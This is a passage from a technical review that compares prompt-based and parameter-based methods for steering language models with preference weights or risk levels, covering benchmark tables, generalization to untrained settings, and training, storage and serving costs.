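The prompts in these two tasks put the prompted model at a disadvantage. Every maths problem included an instruction that the model "MUST follow" the formatting rules, even when the line at the end gave the rules a weight of zero. Every rewriting request included an instruction to find a "balanced operating point", even when the line put all the weight on privacy. LambdaMix received the same messages, but its weights act on the parameters and don't have to override an instruction in the text. A prompted model could be trained to ignore the contradiction, but it would have to learn this as well as how to follow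 the weights. The helpfulness and harmlessness task had no such conflict, so it is the fairest comparison of the three.

### MAESTRO against Panacea and RiC

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an older model, and reported results over five random seeds. The table shows their results on BeaverTails, where "mean" is a method's weighted reward averaged over the eleven tested weights and "lowest" is its smallest weighted reward at any of them. Bone Soups, a 2025 variant of rewarded soups, trains each model on a mixture of the rewards before averaging the models' parameters.

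| Method | Harmless, helpful: hypervolume | Mean | Lowest | Humorous, helpful: hypervolume | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 4.55 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

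MAESTRO led on every measure, and its leads over Panacea and RiC were many times larger than the variation between seeds. Lee and colleagues found their widest margin on BeaverTails, even though its prompts are longer than those in HH-RLHF, the other conversation dataset. Longer prompts could hurt a prompted model because the weights make up less of the text it reads. Lee and colleagues attribute the margin to training the model's response to the weights directly on the reward.

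The result was less clear for summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives barely conflict. MAESTRO had a higher hypervolume than Panacea, 1.48 against 0.79, but Panacea had the highest mean weighted reward, 0.67 against 0.60. How well Panacea served users depended more on their weights. Its weighted reward ranged from −0.62 at the worst weights to 2.52 at the best, while MAESTRO's ranged from −0.28 to 1.87.

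RiC's poor results are evidence against asking for target rewards. They are only weak evidence about prompts in general, because MAESTRO also uses a prompt. *ParetoHqD* (2025) likewise found that RiC's results were unevenly spread and missed many trade-offs, and attributed this to the rule that converts weights into targets.

Panacea's results are more surprising, because Lee and colleagues found it behind rewarded soups on the same dataset where Zhong and colleagues had found it far ahead. Zhong and colleagues' method of averaging the soups may have made that baseline unusually weak. It may also have mattered that Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea in their own training program, though they made some effort to treat it fairly by trying three learning rates and choosing between them on separate validation data.

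Some of MAESTRO's lead over Panacea could come from its adaptive sampling rather than from putting the weights in the prompt, because Panacea drew its preference weights for training from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues didn't train Panacea with adaptive sampling. Using the prompt can't alone explain MAESTRO's success, since MO-ODPO also puts the weights there and collapsed in their setup.

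### An ordering that fits all three studies

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field into prompt-based and parameter-based methods, as most papers do. The three studies contradict each other only if all parameter-based methods are treated as one method. None of them tested MAESTRO against CLP or LambdaMix. Where the studies overlap, their results agree. Prompting beat Panacea on BeaverTails, and also on PKU-SafeRLHF with all four of the newer models. On conversations and summaries, the results mostly fit a single ranking, in which jointly trained parameter sets come first, prompting comes second, and Panacea and final-layer CLP do no better than prompting.

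One possible reason is that the preference weights can change far less of the model in Panacea and final-layer CLP than in LambdaMix or full CLP. However, Panacea steered well in its developers' own experiments, so a small change to each matrix can be enough to produce a wide range of behaviour.

The methods also differ in how quickly they learn, which seems at least as important. In CLP and LambdaMix, the weights scale the gradient that each set of parameters receives, so the sets begin to differ as soon as training favours different responses at different weights. A prompted model has only one set of parameters, so it must learn that a few numbers in its input predict which responses will earn a reward, and learning this increases the weighted reward only slightly. This would explain why prompting needed about six times as many steps as CLP to become steerable.

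### Whether the prompted models had enough training

If a prompted model learns slowly, its results should depend heavily on the amount of training, which differs a lot between the two studies from 2026. Both used about 30,000 responses to train a prompted model. Karouzos and Aletras used each response for one update, with a learning rate of 0.000001 and an adapter of rank 8. For MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues went through each batch four times, with a learning rate ten times as high and an adapter of rank 64. The algorithms also differ, so these settings aren't exactly comparable, but MAESTRO's model could change much more from the same amount of data.

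Karouzos and Aletras used shared default settings and don't report tuning the learning rate for each baseline. Their prompted model may therefore have been at the same stage as Wang and colleagues' model at 10,000 steps, when quality was good but there was little steerability. Training it for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would test this.

Panacea had an even harder start in the same setup, because its learned scales and shared singular values all begin at zero. The optimizer, AdamW, usually moves a number by no more than the learning rate in one update, and the learning rate falls towards zero during training. Over 500 updates, each of these numbers could reach only about

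$$500 \times 0.000001 \times \tfrac12 = 0.00025.$$

Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea's trained singular values reached at most 0.01. This is consistent with the table above, where Panacea's hypervolume was at most 0.013 higher than the untrained model's. The model in those runs had probably only just begun to train, so the results are weak evidence about what singular values can do. Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence against Panacea because they did tune its learning rate.

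### The effect of a second adapter

LambdaMix has two rank-8 adapters and the prompted model has one. The control versions of LambdaMix, which could barely be steered, help separate the effect of the extra adapter from that of the weights. The table gives hypervolumes on Qwen3.5-9B, including those of the two controls that varied only one setting during training.

| Task | Prompt | Only the mixture varies | Only the reward weights vary | LambdaMix |
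|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 0.776 | 0.814 | 0.796 | 0.874 |
| Correct, follows rules | 0.522 | 0.662 | 0.632 | 0.810 |
| Keeps wording, hides details | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.386 |

On the first two tasks, both controls had a higher hypervolume than prompting. A third control, with both settings fixed at equal weights throughout training, reached 0.820 on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its lead over prompting was nearly half as large as LambdaMix's.

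Karouzos and Aletras give a closer comparison with an ordinary single-adapter model, which they trained for equal weights with the same reward standardization and number of updates as the third control. Its mean scores of 5.04 and 7.75 correspond to a hypervolume of 0.726, far below 0.820. The two models were trained for the same balance, so the difference probably comes from the second adapter or from the adapters' starting values. LambdaMix starts with fairly large random numbers in $A$, so each early update to $B$ changes the model more. Karouzos and Aletras don't report the starting values for the single-adapter baselines.

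LambdaMix's scores at equal weights correspond to 0.787. It therefore beat the single-adapter model at that balance, as Karouzos and Aletras report, but did slightly worse than the control with the same two adapters. Handling every trade-off seems to have slightly lowered its quality at equal weights.

The second adapter can't explain the difference in steerability, because the third control has the same two adapters and its spans were still narrower than the prompted model's. But a prompted model with the same capacity and starting values might learn to use its preference weights faster, and Karouzos and Aletras didn't train one.

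Extra parameters matter less in the study by Wang and colleagues. Their prompted model trained all of its parameters, and the attention version of CLP added only about 20% more parameters to the largest T5 model in the news experiments. This version still beat prompting by a wide margin with Gemini as the judge, and its margin was larger than that of full CLP, which had twice as many parameters.

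### Wording, sampling, model size and chance

The prompts differed in quality. Karouzos and Aletras gave the prompted model only labels such as "pku_helpfulness", "synthpai_utility" and "ifeval_constraint", without the explanations of the objectives that helped MAESTRO. A model can use the rewards to learn what such a label means, but this again takes training.

The choice of training weights could also have favoured one method. Karouzos and Aletras describe a schedule of training weights for LambdaMix but don't say which weights the prompted model saw. If it saw the same ones, it had few examples with intermediate weights, and no one searched for a better distribution. Prompted models were sensitive to the training weights in every study that varied them, while CLP's results barely changed.

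Model size explains less. Across the three Qwen models, the prompted model's harmlessness span grew with model size, from 0.15 to 0.38 to 1.21, in line with the results on T5. Its helpfulness span showed no clear trend, at 0.48, 0.30 and 0.42, and on the 27-billion-parameter model it was still less than half of LambdaMix's 1.11. MAESTRO worked well on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so a prompted model doesn't need to be large or recent to follow weights.

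Chance is a problem mainly for the small differences. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds, and the standard deviation of the hypervolume was usually 1 to 5% of the mean, though it reached 11% for RiC on humour and helpfulness. Karouzos and Aletras report no repeated training runs. HoE's 3% lead over LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B could easily be noise. LambdaMix's helpfulness span, six times as wide as the prompted model's, is unlikely to be noise, especially since LambdaMix had the wider spans on all four models.

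### Using both routes together

The two routes can be combined, and Wang and colleagues also tried CLP with the weights in the prompt. This made full CLP slightly more steerable for factual consistency and overlap with the human summary, and made little difference for consistency and quality. It never made the results worse, but the final-layer version remained hard to steer.

Full CLP was already steerable in these experiments, so there was little for the prompt to improve. Combining the prompt and parameter routes might help more where the parameters can change only a little, as in Panacea, or where the objectives need explaining. Lee and colleagues regard MAESTRO's choice of training weights as complementary to methods that increase what a conditioned model can represent. Neither they nor Karouzos and Aletras tested such a combination.

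### The comparison that is missing

None of the three studies compares a well-trained prompted model with a well-trained mixture of adapters. Lee and colleagues left out CLP, and LambdaMix appeared after their paper. Karouzos and Aletras didn't include MAESTRO, and their prompted baseline lacked MAESTRO's adaptive sampling, explanations of the objectives and larger adapter.

A fair test would train both methods from the same starting model, with the same total adapter size, the same distribution of preference weights and a learning rate tuned separately for each. It would run each method several times and continue training until neither improved, since the prompted model may need longer. It would also report spans and reversals alongside hypervolume. Lee and colleagues report neither spans nor reversals. They do report the gap between the best-served and worst-served weights, but they point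 out that this gap can also be small for a model that ignores the weights.

Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours jointly trained parameter sets when training is short, because they became steerable sooner on T5 and had wider spans on all four newer models. This evidence doesn't show that they would keep their advantage over a prompted model trained as thoroughly as MAESTRO.

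## How well does each route handle weights it was not trained on?

The direct comparisons mostly tested models at weights that training had covered or had come close to. Users may also make requests that differ from the training in one of four ways:

- The weights lie between trained ones, such as 0.37 for a model trained in steps of 0.1.
- The weights lie beyond the trained range.
- The request names an objective that training left out.
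- The objectives are the same, but a different reward model scores them.

### Weights between trained ones

If a model is trained on continuously sampled weights, a new weight will usually match one from training or be very close to it. Suppose a program draws 30,000 weight vectors for two objectives, spreads them evenly over the range and writes them into the prompt as whole percentages. Rounding leaves only 101 possible settings, so the model trains on most of them about 300 times, and a test at 37% repeats a setting from training. If the weights go into the parameters without rounding, the nearest training weight is typically less than 0.0001 away.

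Such a test becomes harder with more objectives. If weights are whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible weight vectors for three objectives and about 4.6 million for five, so 30,000 draws cover less than 1% of the vectors for five. Even then, most test vectors are within a few percentage points of one used in training.

MOC's fixed list of 11 weight vectors leaves gaps between them. He and colleagues drew four random sets of vectors that weren't on the list and gave them to the trained model. The rewards still followed the weights and covered a wide range, both when humour was paired with helpfulness and when harmlessness was. They describe this as interpolation, because the list included both extremes. They also suggest that MOC can handle preferences very different from the trained ones, but with two objectives no weight can be more than 0.05 from one on the list. In the toy problem,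 where the best answer changes at 0.25 and 0.75, a model that treats 0.37 like 0.4 gives the right answer.

MOC's results dominated RiC's in most of these tests, but RiC receives targets computed from the weights rather than the weights themselves. Its main rule turns weights of (0.37, 0.63) into targets of 1.9 and 4.0. The 1.9 is common in RiC's training data, and the 4.0 is unusual, but RiC also receives 4.0 at ordinary weights. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well RiC handles new weights.

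LambdaMix can mix its two adapters using weights it was not trained on, such as (0.37, 0.63), and a small change in the weights makes a small change in the model's parameters. The probabilities of the model's responses therefore also change continuously, though they may change steeply. A prompt changes in discrete steps, because "0.37" and "0.4" are different text, and the model must have learned that they mean nearly the same thing. MO-ODPO rounds its training weights to one decimal place, so "0.37" never appears in its training prompts. A developer can avoid this problem by rounding users' weights in the same way.

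LambdaMix had few reversals on helpfulness and harmlessness, although its training schedule mostly used equal or nearly extreme weights. This suggests that mixed adapters interpolate well, but Karouzos and Aletras didn't hold out any weights to test this.

### Training and testing at different risk levels

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, held out some settings and tried both routes. Users set a risk level instead of objective weights. The method uses only one reward, such as safety, and the risk level determines how much the model's worst responses count.

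The measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level $\alpha$ is the average score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the responses to a prompt. Level 0.2 averages the worst fifth, and level 1 averages all the responses.

Suppose a model's ten responses to a prompt score 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 2 and −4. They average 6, but the worst two average −1. Another model's responses all score 5, so it is worse at level 1 but much better at level 0.2. The ranking switches between levels 0.7 and 0.8.

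The training program uses an equivalent formula that doesn't require sorting the responses:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_\eta\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \eta - G)\big]\Big\}.$$

$G$ is a response's reward minus its drift penalty, and $\eta$ is a threshold. At level 0.2, each point below the threshold counts five times. In the example, only one response falls below a threshold of 2, by 6 points. The average shortfall across all responses is 0.6 points, or 3 after multiplying by five, so the result is $2 - 3 = -1$, as before. A small network trained alongside the language model predicts the threshold from the prompt and the level.

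The researchers trained at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They compared three ways of giving the model the level:

- The prompt version states the number and explains that a lower one means stricter safety.
- The attention version adds five low-rank adapters to each adapted matrix in the attention layers, and a small network turns the level into five mixing weights that sum to one.
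- The final-layer version mixes five adapters in the same way, but only in the layer that produces the logits.

The models had to continue film reviews positively, continue text without toxic language, or respond safely to harmful requests. For each test prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst ones, which meant the worst 13 at level 0.2.

Both parameter versions did better overall than the trained prompt version on Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, two base models from 2023. The attention version was only slightly ahead of the final-layer version, although CLP had steered poorly when only its final layer depended on the weights. These tasks may be easier to control from the final layer, because making some words more or less likely can make a text more positive or less toxic.

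Pythia models are a hard case for prompting because they had no instruction training before this experiment. The parameter route's overall lead also doesn't show that prompts generalize worse to new levels, since a model that does badly at the trained levels will probably do badly between them too.

### The scores at held-out levels

The table gives the safety scores for Pythia-70M at the held-out levels. Higher is better, and the standard deviations over five training runs are mostly around 0.2. The separate models come from an earlier method that trains each model for one fixed level.

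| Model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention version | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Separate model for level 0.1 only | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Averaged logits of two neighbouring separate models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| Untrained model with the level in its prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

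The attention version scored within 0.04 of models trained specifically for the tested levels. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model over a hundred times larger, it scored between 8.68 and 9.44, again about the same as the separate models. The last row isn't a fair measure of prompting, because the model in that row wasn't trained with the prompt.

However, the third row shows that these scores hardly test whether a model follows the level. The model trained for level 0.1 behaves the same at every setting, yet it scores at most 0.06 below the attention version in the table. The toxicity results are similar. Adjusting to the level made a clear difference to the mean score only on film reviews at level 0.8, where the attention version scored 0.90 and the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79.

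In a better test of control, the researchers varied the level they gave the attention version but always measured the worst fifth of its responses. As the level rose from 0.16 to 0.46, the safety score fell from 8.55 to 6.12, so the model did become less cautious. At 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46 it scored 6.82, 6.48 and 6.12, between the scores of the separate models for level 0.3 (7.01) and level 0.5 (5.75). This is good evidence that mixed adapters can interpolate smoothly.

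Individual responses from the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed less neatly. One user wanted the mailman to hand over a neighbour's packages. At level 0.2, the model called this illegal and unethical. At 0.6, it also suggested asking the mailman politely, and at 0.8 it gave confused advice about refusing gifts. The reward fell from 4.81 to 1.37 to −0.62, but the last answer was less coherent as well as less cautious.

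### How many parameter sets the risk levels need

The table shows how the attention version's average held-out score changes with the number of adapters, compared with using five.

| Adapters | Safety | Film reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.6% | −6.5% | −13.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | +0.4% | +3.2% | +3.5% |
| 32 | −0.6% | −2.3% | −3.5% |

With one adapter, the mixing weight is always 1 because the weights must sum to 1, so this version can't respond to the level. The first row therefore compares a conditioned model with an unconditioned one. The added parameters more than triple when the number of adapters rises from five to 16, but the gain on film reviews is only 0.02 to 0.03 points. That is far less than the standard deviation of about 0.2 between training runs, so there is no clear benefit beyond five. The experiment doesn't show that five are necessary, because the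 researchers didn't report results for two, three or four.

### A bound based on the spacing of trained levels

The paper proves that the loss at untrained levels depends on how close together the trained ones are. Suppose the model's CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value at every trained level, and neighbouring trained levels are at most $h$ apart. At any level between them, the model then falls short of the best achievable value by at most

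$$\varepsilon + 2Lh.$$

The proof uses a nearby trained level and a constant $L$ that limits how quickly the best achievable score and the model's own score can change with the level. Moving to the trained level changes the best achievable score by at most $Lh$. The model's shortfall there is at most $\varepsilon$, and moving back changes the model's own score by at most another $Lh$.

The bound is too loose to be informative at the spacing used in the experiments. $L$ is at least the range of possible penalized rewards divided by the lowest level. With a lowest level of 0.1 and a spacing of 0.2, $2Lh$ is at least four times that range, but no model can lose more than the range itself. The spacing would have to be below 0.05 for the bound to be smaller than the range. In the experiments, doubling the spacing by training only at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 lowered the safety scores by at most 0.05.

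The proof also assumes that response probabilities change smoothly with the level. Mixed adapters satisfy this assumption more easily than prompts do, because their mixing weights are a smooth function of the level.

### From risk levels to preference weights

The risk results transfer only partly to preference weights, because risk levels conflict much less than objectives do. In the exact solution of the penalized problem, every response has the same penalized reward:

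$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x).$$

If all of a model's responses to a prompt have the same penalized reward, the worst fifth has the same average as the whole set. No other model has a higher overall average, so this model is optimal at every risk level, and a perfectly trained model could ignore the level.

The separate models in the experiments did differ, but this must be because of limits in their training or capacity. One trained at level 0.9 scored only 5.57 at level 0.2. With preference weights, even an ideal model would have to behave differently as the weights change. In the toy problem, a model trained only on weights near the extremes would be rewarded for A and B and might never learn to give C. Interpolating between levels of caution is easier than finding an answer like C. A closer test would train models for both routes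 on the same few preference weights, with wide gaps between them, but none of the studies of these methods did this.

### Weights beyond the trained range

Preference weights lie between 0 and 1, so a model trained at both extremes has no valid weights outside its training range. Extrapolation becomes a problem when training included few or no weights near the extremes.

The model that Lee and colleagues trained with a Dirichlet concentration of (5, 5) almost never saw extreme weights, so it comes close to a test of weights it was not trained on. It still covered the same span as MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, which suggests that a prompted model can extend a trend to weights it has rarely seen. On humour and helpfulness, it failed to separate even the intermediate weights, so its collapse there isn't specifically a failure to extrapolate.

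The risk study ran a small test of the parameter route, training the attention version only at levels 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and then setting it to 0.8. Its safety score was 9.01, compared with 9.19 after training on the full range, a difference of about one standard deviation. A separate model for level 0.5 scored 9.10 at level 0.8, so moving the control beyond 0.5 brought no visible benefit. The attention version's mixing weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so an extreme level can only produce another blend of the same five adapters.

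LambdaMix's formula has no such limit. Weights of (1.2, −0.2) would strengthen one adapter and subtract part of the other. When Dimitriadis and colleagues subtracted an adapter in their test on overlapping digits, the network also lost some accuracy on the other digit. The formula produces parameters for any weights, with no guarantee that they work well.

DPA accepts valid directions outside its training range of 0° to −45°. A user who wants longer answers might ask for +20°, which gives verbosity a positive weight. DPA never selects a training response for being long, so its loss doesn't determine what the model does with this request. The model might write longer answers or treat the direction like 0°. Directions below −45° at least continue a trend in the data towards shorter answers. A developer who wants to offer positive directions should train on them.

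RiC uses targets outside the range of its training data even at ordinary weights, since its main rule sets them to (4, 4) when the weights are equal. It produced good Pareto fronts in its developers' tests, but those results don't show that higher targets would give better answers, or that the model would handle a target of 6 the same way.

### Objectives that training left out

A parameter set tied to one objective has no place for a new one. Suppose a developer has trained LambdaMix on harmlessness and helpfulness and wants to add humour. The formula needs a third adapter, $B_3A_3$, which is zero before training. Weights of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) would then give

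$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\big(0.25\,B_1A_1 + 0.25\,B_2A_2 + 0\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is again LambdaMix's scaling constant. Half the weight is on humour, but its only effect is to halve the change that the other two adapters make at equal weights. The model moves back towards its starting point and doesn't become funnier. Panacea has the same problem, because a new singular value needs a pair of directions that training has never linked to humour.

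The new objective requires new training, but the developer could train only the third adapter and leave the others unchanged. This is simple with rewarded soups, since the developer can train another model and include it in the average. If the existing adapters were trained jointly, they were never trained in a mixture with the new one, so this might give worse results than training all three together.

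A prompt can name a new objective without retraining the model. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking a MAESTRO model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to trade off humour and helpfulness, and by doing the reverse with another model. They changed only the text before the user's question, including the descriptions of the objectives. On both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, the models covered most of a front for the new pair. Their scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts.

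Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to read and act on a preference, rather than how to respond to particular objectives. The test only partly supports this, because helpfulness appears in both pairs of objectives. The humour and helpfulness rewards usually conflict, so a model that has learned to be less helpful when the prompt says "20% helpful" might get a higher humour score without understanding the word "humorous". The model may also have learned in earlier training to follow instructions to be brief and casual, which the description of humour includes. Testing a pair in which both objectives are new, such as formality and brevity, would separate these explanations.

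A prompt can introduce a new objective only if its wording tells the model what the objective is. MOC uses the prompt route, but its prompt marks objectives without describing them, so a new marker would have no meaning to the model without more training.

A parameter-level method could accept new objectives if its input described them. For example, a user of Kobalczyk and colleagues' hypernetwork could choose the funnier response in several pairs, which would give the hypernetwork some information about the new preference. Whether it could use that information would depend on how varied the preferences in its training were. Among the methods that use stated weights, only the prompt route has been tested on objectives absent from training.

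### New reward models for the same objectives

A model can score well by learning the quirks of its reward models instead of the qualities they are meant to measure. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored each method's responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. RiC's front collapsed to well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning.

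Lee and colleagues attribute RiC's result to its prompt, which specifies target scores on particular reward models. A response that scores 4 on one reward model may not score highly on another, even if both measure harmlessness. The explanation is plausible, but methods that use reinforcement learning are also trained on those reward models' scores and can exploit their quirks. The test doesn't separate the effect of the target scores from the effects of RiC's other differences, such as its supervised training. MAESTRO, which is also prompted, kept its lead, so the weakness isn't common to all prompted models.

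The HH-RLHF results are harder to interpret because the original harmlessness model rewards refusing innocent questions, while the new one penalizes it. As a result, every method appears to get worse on both objectives when most of the weight is on harmlessness, so BeaverTails gives a clearer comparison.

The risk study included a similar check on the parameter route, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. On the safety task, the separate models trained for each tested level won 52.5 to 56.4% of comparisons with the attention version, in line with their slightly higher reward scores. The best of the five models trained at fixed levels won only 41.5 to 47.3% of its comparisons with the attention version. The attention version's results therefore don't depend entirely on the reward model used to train it.

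These checks don't show which route handles a new reward model better. Lee and colleagues' comparison included only one jointly trained parameter-level method, Panacea, and they don't report a separate result for it under the new reward models. The risk study's judge compared the attention version with an untrained prompted model, which won at most 1.1% of the safety comparisons. It didn't compare the attention version with the trained prompted model.

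## What does each route cost to train, store and serve?

Training one conditioned model costs about as much as training one ordinary model, whether the preference weights go into the prompt or the parameters. The two routes differ more in how easily they serve many users at once and in who can change the preference weights.

### Training time on the same hardware

Lee and colleagues measured, in GPU hours, the total training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. A GPU hour is one graphics processor, here an Nvidia A100, running for an hour.

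| Method | Final models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each tested weight vector | 11 | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 1 | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

The separate models and the rewarded soups both averaged 9.27 hours per model, so MAESTRO took about as many hours as training one model for a single fixed trade-off. Its adaptive sampling needs eight extra responses for every 64 it trains on, which evidently adds little time. Lee and colleagues attribute the longer training times of RiC and Panacea to additional stages or passes through the data, so Panacea's figure doesn't show that singular values are slow to train.

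*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* gives a cleaner comparison of the two routes because it uses the same training method for both. The table shows the costs for Pythia-70M, with memory in GiB. The first row is the earlier method that trains for one fixed risk level.

| Version | Added parameters | Peak memory | Hours per 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed level | 0 | 13 GiB | 1.30 |
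| Prompt | 0 | 14 GiB | 1.40 |
| Attention layers | 0.74 million | 15 GiB | 1.40 |
| Final layer | 2.03 million | 23 GiB | 1.50 |

Mixing five adapters in the attention layers took no longer than reading the level from the prompt. Mixing them in the final layer took much more memory, probably because that layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary and each adapter adds its own set of scores. The vocabulary makes up an unusually large part of such a small model, so the difference should be smaller on larger models.

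### Why GPU hours from different papers can't be ranked

In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported 153.2 GPU hours for RiC, 622.7 for rewarded soups and 1,477.1 for five separate models. The claim that RiC needs about 10% of the computation of multi-objective reinforcement learning comes from these figures. They aren't directly comparable with MAESTRO's 8.95 hours, because Yang and colleagues used V100s, an older type of GPU, and stored the model's numbers in 8 bits to save memory.

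Even the ratios of training hours within each paper disagree. RiC took about half as many hours as one reinforcement learning run for Yang and colleagues (153 against 295), but more than twice as many for Lee and colleagues (20.1 against 9.3). The likely reason is dataset size. Reinforcement learning went through each dataset once, and Yang and colleagues' dataset, HH-RLHF, has 161,000 training prompts, while Lee and colleagues' dataset, BeaverTails, has 30,000. RiC instead trains for a fixed number of steps. The hours for one reinforcement learning run were lower by a factor of 32 in the later study, but by only about six after adjusting for the smaller dataset. RiC's hours were lower by a similar factor, 7.6.

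The 10% figure also depends on how many separate models the researchers count. With eleven models instead of five, RiC's share in the 2024 study would have been about 5%. The amount of training used for rewarded soups also varies between studies. Lee and colleagues gave each soup model a full training run, so two objectives required twice as much training as one. Wang and colleagues, who developed CLP, instead split 30,000 steps between the two soup models, so the total matched CLP's.

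Yang and colleagues report that RiC's first stage took 54.0 hours for 20,000 training steps. Each later round took 49.6 hours for only 4,000 steps, so most of that time probably went into generating and scoring 20,000 new responses. A developer who finds the first stage sufficient can skip the later rounds and save almost two thirds of the total time.

### Equal numbers of training responses

Karouzos and Aletras compare training by counting the responses each method generates, so differences in hardware don't affect the comparison. LambdaMix and their prompted model each generated 32,000. The parameter counts are for Qwen3.5-9B.

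| Method | Training runs | Responses | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million |
| Merging two separately trained adapters | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million |
| Five separate models | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million |

Karouzos and Aletras point out that these counts don't measure elapsed time. The counts also don't show how many responses a method needs before users can steer it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a run of 30,000 steps with the 220-million-parameter T5 took eight hours on 16 TPU chips, Google's equivalent of GPUs, and about three of those hours were evaluation. Excluding evaluation, the 10,000 steps that CLP needed to become steerable would take about 27 chip hours, and the prompted model's 60,000 steps would take about 160.

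Prompting doesn't have to start that slowly. With 32 prompts per step, 60,000 steps amount to 1.9 million responses, whereas MAESTRO learned to follow the weights from about 30,000, though with a much larger model. The search for good training weights may use more compute than the slow start, and it is easier to overlook. MO-ODPO tried five Dirichlet concentrations, and five full runs at MAESTRO's 9 GPU hours each would take 45 GPU hours. Adaptive sampling avoids this search, and CLP is less sensitive to the choice.

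The parameter route limits how many weight vectors a model is trained on. CLP draws one vector for each batch, because forming a new set of parameters for every prompt would be slower. LambdaMix uses one vector for each of its 500 updates, so it trains on at most 500 vectors in a run. MAESTRO can put a different weight vector in every prompt and trains on tens of thousands of them.

### Storage as objectives are added

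LambdaMix stores twice as many adapter parameters as the prompted model, but both amounts are small next to the base model's 9 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, LambdaMix's adapters take 26 MB, the prompted model's adapter takes 13 MB, and the base model takes about 18 GB. A prompted model doesn't always have the smaller adapter. MAESTRO's adapter has rank 64, so it has four times as many parameters per matrix as LambdaMix's two rank-8 adapters combined.

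The differences grow with more objectives. The table shows how many numbers each method stores for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, excluding the frozen original, if there is one. The prompted model has a rank-8 adapter, and Panacea has eight shared singular values.

| Method | 2 objectives | 10 objectives | Added per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0 |
| Panacea | 81,929 | 147,465 | 8,192 |
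| LambdaMix | 131,072 | 655,360 | 65,536 |
| Full CLP | 33.6 million | 167.8 million | 16.8 million |

The LambdaMix figure for ten objectives is an extrapolation, because Karouzos and Aletras tested only two objectives and leave larger sets to future work. In PARM's guiding model, each objective adds just 16 parameters per matrix.

The attention version of CLP copies only about 20% of the largest T5 model, so its total size for $m$ objectives is $0.8 + 0.2m$ times the original, or 1.2 times for two objectives and 2.8 times for ten.

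In the risk study, the developer can choose how many parameter sets to mix, regardless of the number of objectives. Storage grows from 0.74 million added parameters for five sets to 4.73 million for 32. A network like the one that sets the study's mixing weights could take ten preference weights and mix five adapters, but this might limit the trade-offs the model can offer.

Prompting adds text instead of parameters. MAESTRO's instructions for two objectives take about 56 words, or perhaps 80 tokens, and each further objective needs another line of description. RiC adds only a marker and a number per objective. Wang and colleagues repeat each weight five times in their prompt, and they note that prompting uses up part of the context, the amount of text a model can read at once.

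### Serving users with different weights at once

A server usually processes many requests together in a batch. To generate each token, the GPU must read the model's parameters from memory, and one read is enough for every request in the batch. Batching therefore works best when all requests use the same parameters.

If three users ask for weights of (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), a prompted model processes them like any other batch, because the requests differ only in their text.

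Panacea needs slightly more work. For an input $x$ to one of its adapted matrices, the server computes

$$W_0x + U\,\Sigma(\mathbf{w})\,V^\top x.$$

The adapter multiplies $x$ by $V^\top$ to get ten numbers, multiplies those by the user's diagonal entries, and multiplies the result by $U$. All three users share $W_0$, $U$ and $V$, and only their last two diagonal entries differ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the adapter adds about 0.5% to the number of multiplications. Zhong and colleagues' published code writes a single weight vector into each layer, so a developer would have to change it to serve the three users in one batch.

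LambdaMix can work in the same way. Placing its two adapters side by side gives

$$w_1B_1A_1 + w_2B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}B_1 & B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1I & 0\\ 0 & w_2I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\ A_2\end{pmatrix},$$

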